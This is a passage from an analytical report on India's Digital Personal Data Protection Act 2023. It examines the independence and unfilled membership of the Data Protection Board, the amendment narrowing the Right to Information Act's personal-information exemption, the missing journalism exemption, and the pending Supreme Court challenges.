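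The Act protects the Board's independence best on government orders, because it dropped the government's power to issue binding directions. The government can refer cases to the Board, demand information from it and ask it to change or cancel a direction the Board has given a company, but the Board decides whether to agree.

### IFF's argument and proposals

Suppose an online service run by MeitY leaks its users' records and a user complains. The Board members hearing the case would have been chosen through a committee headed by the ministry's secretary. They would depend on the ministry's budget and perhaps on officials it lends them, and the government would soon decide whether to reappoint them. Any fine they imposed on the ministry would go back to the government. Rule 19 bars members from voting on items in which they have an interest, but it is unlikely to cover a conflict that every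 member shares.

This argument is about incentives and does not prove that members would favour the government. Governments appoint many officials who later rule against them, but those officials usually have more protection than a short, renewable term. The complainant would have good reason to doubt the Board even if its members were fair.

Most of IFF's proposals concern how members are selected. Verma and colleagues made the proposals in 2020 for the Authority, but nearly all would suit the Board equally well.

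| IFF's proposal | Outcome in the Act, the Rules and practice |
|---|---|
| Judicial and outside members on the selection committee | Partly met. Each committee has two experts chosen by the government, but no judge |
| An open call for applications | Met. The government advertised the posts in May 2026 |
| A public record of the committee's proceedings | Not met. The Rules do not require one |
| A bar on people with vested political or business interests | Partly met. The Act disqualifies members with conflicting "financial or other" interests but does not mention politics |
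| No binding government directions | Met. The Act contains no such power |
| Regulators in each state | Not met. India will have one Board, working mainly online |

IFF wanted state regulators because it feared that one national body would build up a long backlog. Five people on the Board will be responsible for complaints from a country of 1.4 billion, although the chairperson may let members hear cases alone, and online hearings will save people a journey to Delhi.

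Adding a judge to the selection committee would make the first appointment more independent but would do little about the government's control over reappointment. To address that, Parliament would need to restore a longer single term or let someone outside the government decide on reappointment. Petitions before the Supreme Court also challenge the appointment rules.

### The case for the Board

The Press Information Bureau describes the Board as "an independent body that oversees compliance", and section 28(1) of the Act requires it to function as one. A person who could show that an official had interfered in a case could rely on that requirement in court, but it does not change who appoints, renews or funds the members. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, warns against assuming that a regulator is independent once Parliament has passed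 a law creating it.

The Board only adjudicates, as its defenders can also point out. It must follow natural justice, give reasons and hear the people concerned, and it does not make policy that ministers might want to control. This explains why the Act could do without binding directions, but it also makes independence more important. A body that decides disputes between citizens and the state does a court's work, and people expect a court to be further from the government than a body that writes technical standards.

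The government cannot dismiss a Board member during her fixed term just because it dislikes her ruling, nor can it cut her pay. But the term lasts only two years, and this protection is weakest near the end, when the government is considering whether to reappoint her.

The right of appeal is a better safeguard. Anyone aggrieved by an order or direction of the Board has 60 days to appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT), which can change the order or set it aside. The tribunal should try to decide within six months, and its decisions can be appealed to the Supreme Court on points of law. A complainant who thought the Board had been too lenient with a ministry could therefore ask the tribunal to review the evidence.

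An appeal is less useful against delay. The Board can keep extending an inquiry as long as it records its reasons, and until it makes an order there may be nothing to appeal against. The complainant could ask a High Court to make the Board act, but section 39 bars ordinary civil courts from hearing her case. She will also have spent time on the data fiduciary's own grievance process, which she must exhaust before approaching the Board.

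Someone who shares much of IFF's suspicion of the government could still defend the Board. If the government will control whatever regulator it creates, people, companies, newspapers and charities may be safer with a narrow Board than with a powerful Authority. The proposed Authority would have made regulations for the whole economy, and under the 2021 Bill it would have had to obey the government on every matter. Burman warned in 2022 that such a new and inexperienced body might overreach. The Board cannot make regulations, and it can open an inquiry only after a complaint, a breach report, a reference from a government or a direction from a court. It also may not seize equipment if this could disrupt someone's daily work.

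This argument holds for inspections and investigations but not for rule-making, because dropping the Authority left that power with the government, which is one of the largest bodies the rules govern. A Board that cannot start its own inquiries will also have difficulty finding misuse that the victims do not know about, which is a particular problem with government databases.

The Board needs members whose positions are secure, even if its remit is narrow, because it has a role in blocking companies' services. If it has fined a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block public access to the company's service, and the government can then order the block. The government cannot use this power without a written reference from the Board, so the Board's independence protects companies and their users as well as people with complaints against the state. Parliament could keep the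 Board small and still give its members longer terms and give outsiders a say in appointments.

### A Board without members

The government established the Board on 13 November 2025 and set its membership at four, according to DPDP Wiki, a compliance website. With the chairperson, the full Board will have five people. Soon after the Rules came out, the IT secretary said the ministry was preparing the appointment process, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *Data Protection Board appointment modalities being readied*. The ministry invited applications on 6 May 2026, almost six months after the Board was set up, and gave candidates 30 days to apply.

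The conditions in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members* (2026) favour senior officials. Candidates must be at least 55 and must leave at 65, although the Act sets neither limit. A chairperson must have held a post at least equivalent to additional secretary, one of the highest ranks in a ministry, or have been no more than one level below the head of a reputable academic, policy or research institution or a large company. Other members can be somewhat less senior. A lawyer or technologist who has always worked independently would apparently not qualify, however expert. The ministry sent the circular to ministries and state governments, and the form asks for the applicant's date of entry into service and a certificate from her employer. The ministry also advertised publicly, so outsiders could apply, but the process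 seems designed for people already in government.

The posts were still empty on 14 November 2026, more than five months after applications for them closed, according to Hindustan Times. The same day, the ministry announced a portal for consent managers' applications, which the Board is to assess, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). On 26 November, Nisha Verma asked in the legal publication LiveLaw whether the Board was ready for these applications.

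The Board has not decided any cases, and it cannot until it has members. In mid-2026 PAI listed the Board's first decisions as "awaited". Most of its powers to hear complaints do not begin until May 2027, so the government still has time to appoint members before most of the work arrives. But Raghvendra Kumar Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, describes a growing number of cases in which courts already refer litigants to the Board.

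## The change to the Right to Information Act and the Supreme Court challenge

The change to the RTI Act has applied since November 2025, although the data protection Act's exemptions for the state have not yet taken effect and the Board has no members. The RTI Act lets citizens ask public bodies for records, which the bodies must supply unless an exemption in section 8 applies. Section 44(3) of the data protection Act widened the exemption for personal information in section 8(1)(j).

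### The old and new exemption

Under the old clause, an officer could withhold personal information if disclosing it had no relationship to any public activity or interest, or if it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. The officer still had to release the information if satisfied that the larger public interest justified it. A proviso barred officers from denying anyone information that they could not deny to Parliament or a state legislature.

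Section 44(3) replaced all this with "information which relates to personal information", as quoted in Supreme Court Observer's *Synopsis Venkatesh Nayak v Union of India* (2026). The government first proposed the change in the 2022 draft. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Revisiting Right to Information in India* points out that officers now need to decide only whether the information is personal. The RTI Act does not define "personal information". If officers borrow the data protection Act's definition of personal data, which covers any data about an identifiable individual, they will find personal data in almost every government file.

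The loss of the proviso may matter less than the loss of the public interest test. Jairam Ramesh, an opposition member of Parliament, told the minister that the proviso had covered every exemption in section 8(1), according to The Wire. That is doubtful, because Parliament had attached the proviso to clause (j). But the proviso gave applicants a simple argument that an official should not refuse a citizen an answer that a minister would have to give in Parliament.

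### A request for subsidy records

One request shows how the two versions of section 8(1)(j) differ. In February 2025 Nisha Singh asked the Khadi and Village Industries Commission about subsidies for small businesses that had borrowed from one bank branch in Madhya Pradesh. She wanted the amount for each loan and the supporting documents. According to the Central Information Commission's *Nisha Singh vs Khadi & Village Industries Commission* (2026), the officer handling her request first gave her only totals, six loans and ₹19.75 lakh (just under ₹2 million). After she appealed, he sent six pages with the recipients' names, addresses and bank account numbers blacked out, citing the old version of section 8(1)(j).

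Under the old clause, Singh had a good case for getting the names. The subsidies were public money, so disclosing who received them had a clear link to a public activity. Publishing a small trader's name and the amount she received is much easier to justify than publishing her account number, which would invade her privacy for no benefit. If Singh had evidence that the branch was favouring its managers' relatives, the larger public interest would also have supported disclosure. The officer could have released the names and withheld the account numbers, because section 10 of the RTI Act allows partial disclosure.

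Under the new clause, the officer can withhold a name simply because it identifies someone, without having to consider where the money came from or what Singh suspects. She could still get the totals, and probably the amounts with the names removed, but she could not tell from these whether the branch had favoured anyone.

The old clause also required officers to take a position on the public interest, which applicants could challenge. In 2024 the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research refused to release papers about a professor's leave to serve as a university vice-chancellor, saying that they were personal and "no larger public interest" was involved. The applicant, Rajesh Gill, appealed partly because the officer had given no reasons for the claim about the public interest, according to the Central Information Commission's *Rajesh Gill vs Tata Institute Of Fundamental Research* (2026).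 An officer applying the new clause could refuse a request without addressing the public interest.

Both officers refused under the old law, so its balancing test did not guarantee disclosure. In Girish Ramchandra Deshpande (2012), the Supreme Court had also made officials' records harder to obtain by treating disciplinary notices and assets as personal information, available only if the applicant showed a larger public interest. Disciplinary records were therefore already withheld by default, and the amendment removes an exception to that rule. It makes more difference to lists of people who receive public money, because those lists are plainly linked to a public activity.

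### IFF's case against the amendment

In 2020, IFF expected the data protection law to conflict with the RTI Act, but did not foresee an amendment to the RTI Act. Clause 96 of the 2019 Bill would have given the data protection law priority over other laws, and Verma and colleagues wanted the Bill to say that the RTI Act would prevail in any inconsistency. Section 38 of the 2023 Act instead gives the data protection law priority. But IFF's wording would no longer have helped, because section 44(3) also amended the RTI Act. IFF has since asked for that section's repeal. Apar Gupta also complained that Parliament had passed the law in 2023 "without any meaningful debate".

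Ramesh wrote to Vaishnaw on 23 March 2025, and over 120 opposition members called for repeal three days later. Vaishnaw replied to Ramesh on 10 April, relying on section 3 of the Act, which excludes from the Act's scope personal data that someone has a legal duty to make public. He wrote that information about public representatives and welfare programmes would therefore stay available where other laws require officials to disclose it, and that "this amendment will not restrict disclosure of personal information".

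IFF published a rebuttal, which The Wire reprinted. It argued that section 3 limits only the data protection law, not the exemption in the RTI Act. The RTI Act is often the law that requires disclosure, so once it exempts personal information, section 3 has no duty left to preserve. In an interview with The Wire, Gupta called the minister's reasoning "circular". He added that the data protection law covers only digital data, while the RTI Act also covers paper files, so the RTI Act did not need to be amended to make the two laws consistent.

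IFF is right about section 3. Vaishnaw's answer works where a separate law requires publication, as with the assets that election candidates must declare, but it works less well for welfare lists. Parliament left in place the duty in section 4 of the RTI Act for public bodies to publish details of the beneficiaries of subsidy programmes. But the opening words of section 8(1) override the rest of the Act, so an official could claim that the new exemption defeats that duty.

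The rebuttal also cited earlier reviews. The A.P. Shah committee on privacy had warned in 2012 against letting data protection override the RTI Act. The Srikrishna committee had proposed withholding information only where disclosure risked grave harm, such as identity theft or blackmail. In 2020, however, IFF had warned that the Srikrishna version might also undermine the RTI Act. IFF could consistently prefer a narrow exemption to a complete one, but the Srikrishna committee's support for its position is weaker than the rebuttal suggests.

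Some of IFF's language overstates the effect of the change. IFF argued that public bodies now have "no option" but to refuse, and Gupta described the new clause as a "cold iron statutory bar", but neither mentioned section 8(2) of the RTI Act, which still lets public bodies release exempt information. IFF also feared that officials would label tender documents as private. Officials may try, but tenders mostly contain information about companies, and section 10 would let officials remove individuals' details and release the rest.

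### The government's defence and section 8(2)

The government's main argument is that privacy is a fundamental right and that the RTI Act had to respect it. Vaishnaw wrote that consultations had shown a need to harmonise the rights to privacy and information, and that the amendment would prevent misuse of the RTI Act. The ministry repeated the privacy argument in an August 2025 press release, according to the digital rights group SFLC.in (2025).

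People do misuse the RTI Act to pry, but the old clause could deal with this. In Vijay Prakash, which IFF itself cited in favour of openness, the Delhi High Court refused to give a man his wife's service records for their marital dispute because his interest in them was private. The new clause is simpler and more predictable. An officer can withhold personal information without first deciding how much the public needs to know, and a person who applies for a benefit can be surer that a neighbour will not obtain her file. This is a gain for ordinary people, but the clause gives the same protection to a senior official accused of misconduct.

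Attorney-General R. Venkataramani concluded in a written opinion that the Act did not "dilute" the RTI Act, according to LexisNexis' *DPDP Act does not 'dilute' RTI Act, A-G says in opinion*. The best support for that conclusion is section 8(2) of the RTI Act, under which a public authority may release information despite any exemption or the Official Secrets Act if the public interest outweighs the harm to the protected interests. For example, an authority that had withheld a list of subsidy recipients could use this section to release the names.

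| | Old section 8(1)(j) | Section 8(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The information officer or the appeal authority | The public authority |
| Information linked to a public activity | Open, unless disclosure would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | Exempt unless the authority decides to release it |
| Test | The larger public interest justifies disclosure | The public interest outweighs the harm |
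| Result if the test is met | The exemption does not apply | The authority "may" allow access |
| Parity with Parliament | Yes | No |

Section 8(2) preserves much of the old public interest test, but not the rule that personal information with a public link was normally open. Before the change, Singh would not have had to show any special public interest in the names if the officer had accepted that the subsidies were a public activity and that naming recipients did not unduly invade their privacy. Now she would have to persuade the body that holds the records to make an exception. The RTI Act does not require applicants to give reasons and makes officers justify refusals, but an officer can now justify one by showing that the record concerns an individual. In practice, this leaves the applicant to argue for disclosure.

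Section 8(2) also existed before the amendment, so Parliament did not add it to make up for the loss. The RTI Act still has a separate public interest test for trade secrets, in section 8(1)(d), in addition to section 8(2). It is hard to see why a company's trade secrets should have this extra test for disclosure when personal information about officials does not.

How far section 8(2) makes up for the change depends on how commissions and courts read "may". They could hold that an authority must disclose information when the public interest clearly outweighs the harm, and must give reasons when it refuses. Applicants would then have lost the presumption of openness but kept most of the balancing of public interest against harm. If "may" leaves authorities free to refuse even when the public interest is greater, IFF is close to right in calling the change a bar on disclosure.

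### Refusals since November 2025

The Central Information Commission, which hears appeals against central public bodies, has cited section 44(3) when upholding refusals. In one case, the applicant sought internal correspondence, a committee report and other papers about a loan waiver scheme. The Commission agreed that these involved third parties' personal information and that the applicant had no connection with the matter. In other cases, it upheld refusals to release a named person's service or educational records.

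These decisions do not show that the amendment changed the result. In all three, the Commission relied first on the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling and cited section 44(3) as a further reason. In the case about educational records, the officer had refused the request in November 2024, a year before the amendment took effect, so the new clause could not have been his reason. There is also a good privacy argument for withholding an individual's educational records.

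The loan waiver case is more troubling. A committee's report on a public scheme is not personal information merely because it mentions borrowers, and the Commission could have considered releasing it with their details removed. The Commission could have made the same mistake under the old clause, but the new clause gives it less reason to examine the report closely.

State commissions have reached similar results. In April 2026 the Punjab State Information Commission treated officials' bank balances, income and family property as personal information, although the applicant had argued that disclosure served the public interest.

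A few appeal decisions cannot show how many officers have used the new clause, or how many people have stopped requesting information. Some of the feared losses are unlikely. The Wire listed disclosures under the RTI Act, including the ₹14 crore cost of running the electoral bond scheme and unpaid compensation for victims of violence in Manipur. Those were mostly totals and government records, which the new clause should not affect. Stories about who won a contract, used a false certificate or escaped punishment are more at risk, because they depend on names.

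### Journalists as data fiduciaries

The Act also creates a problem for how reporters use information they already have, because its definition of a data fiduciary has no exception for the press. A newspaper that keeps digital files on the people it investigates easily meets the definition, and a freelance reporter with notes on a laptop may too. Clause 36(e) of the 2019 Bill exempted journalism that followed a code of ethics, but the Act has no equivalent.

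Suppose a reporter is investigating whether an official steered contracts to a friend. She stores the official's phone number, his property records and messages from a source. Once the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, she will generally need his consent to process this data and must tell him what she is collecting and why. That would warn him before publication, and he would probably refuse. The Data Protection Board could fine her or her newspaper up to ₹50 crore for breaching these duties.

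She would have some defences. The Act does not apply to data that the official published himself or that the law required someone to publish. She could also claim the exemption for investigating offences, which private bodies can use. But she may not know at the start whether the official broke any law, and much good journalism concerns waste or hypocrisy that is legal. The government could exempt news organisations by notification, but the press would then depend on the government it reports on for that exemption.

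SFLC.in's *Implications of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 on Press Freedom* considers the missing exemption for journalists together with the change to the RTI Act. The RTI change makes it harder for a reporter to obtain a record naming an official, and the missing exemption makes it riskier for her to keep information about him from other sources. Kumar (2026), in *DPDP Act faces questions over its impact on press freedom*, reports that Vaishnaw denies any intention of restricting the press and points out that the Constitution guarantees its freedom. A reporter could rely on that guarantee in court, but an express exemption would spare her the lawsuit.

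### The petitions

On 10 December 2025, a group of organisations including IFF resolved to keep campaigning against the law and to challenge it in court, according to LexisNexis (2025). This is IFF's last documented involvement in the litigation. Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026) does not name IFF as a petitioner.

The transparency activist Venkatesh Nayak filed the first petition on 2 February 2026. Supreme Court Observer lists it as Writ Petition (Civil) 177 of 2026. The Reporters' Collective, an investigative journalism group, and the journalist Nitin Sethi also went to court, as did the National Campaign for Peoples' Right to Information.

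Nayak's petition covers all three of IFF's main disputes with the government. Besides section 44(3), he challenges the exemptions for investigations and state agencies, the government's power to demand data, and the committees that choose the Board. He also objects to section 33(1), which allows penalties for "significant" breaches without defining the word.

According to LexisNexis, Nayak argues that Parliament's change to the RTI Act violated the right to equality by treating the privacy of public officials like that of ordinary citizens. The argument is strong because an official's decisions at work affect other people in ways that a private person's medical file does not. It would support a narrower exemption for officials, but it does not settle how much the state should reveal about a welfare recipient.

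The National Campaign bases its challenge on proportionality. In a 2019 case about its own judges' records, the Supreme Court considered the old clause and allowed disclosure where the information had a reasonable link to public activity and did not unduly invade privacy. According to Counterview (2026), the campaign argues that Parliament has removed the "structural safeguard" on which that judgment relied. It wants the court to declare the amendment unconstitutional. The government can answer that section 8(2) still provides a safeguard, so the case may depend on whether the Constitution requires a duty to disclose or whether a power to disclose is enough.

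On 16 February 2026 Chief Justice Surya Kant and two other judges issued notice, which formally asks the government to respond, and referred the case to a larger bench. They refused to suspend the law, so officers have been able to keep using the new exemption while the case continues. ThePrint reported that the court stressed the need to balance competing interests. The refusal is weak evidence of who will win, because courts are generally reluctant to suspend an Act of Parliament before hearing both sides in full.

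Three judges, as in February, heard the matter on 7 August. In *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?*, Roy reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether Parliament could prohibit disclosure of all digital personal information or had to take "a proportionate approach". He noted, as Gupta had, that the RTI Act covers far more than digital records. He also asked whether the law had a reasonable basis, given its purpose, for treating personal information more cautiously. His questions suggest that the court takes the petitioners' main argument seriously, but they are not findings. The amendment is also broader than his questions imply, because it covers personal information on paper as well.

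The Digital News Publishers Association joined the challenge in October. Its 21 members include The Hindu, The Indian Express, the Ambani group's Network18 and the Adani group's NDTV. The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body's petition* (2026) notes that DIGIPUB, an association of digital news outlets, and the Editors Guild had raised similar concerns earlier. With large commercial publishers involved, the missing journalism exemption is harder to dismiss as a concern of activists alone.

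The publishers argue that duties to give notice, obtain consent and erase data would obstruct ordinary reporting, and they also challenge the government's power to demand data. On 27 October the court issued notice on their petition and their request for a stay, but the Chief Justice said there would be "no stay without hearing other side" (Roy and Chatterjee, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that the judges stressed the need to balance privacy with press freedom.

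The court listed the publishers' petition for hearing with the earlier ones on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). No outcome appears to have become public by early December, and the new exemption seems to remain in force.
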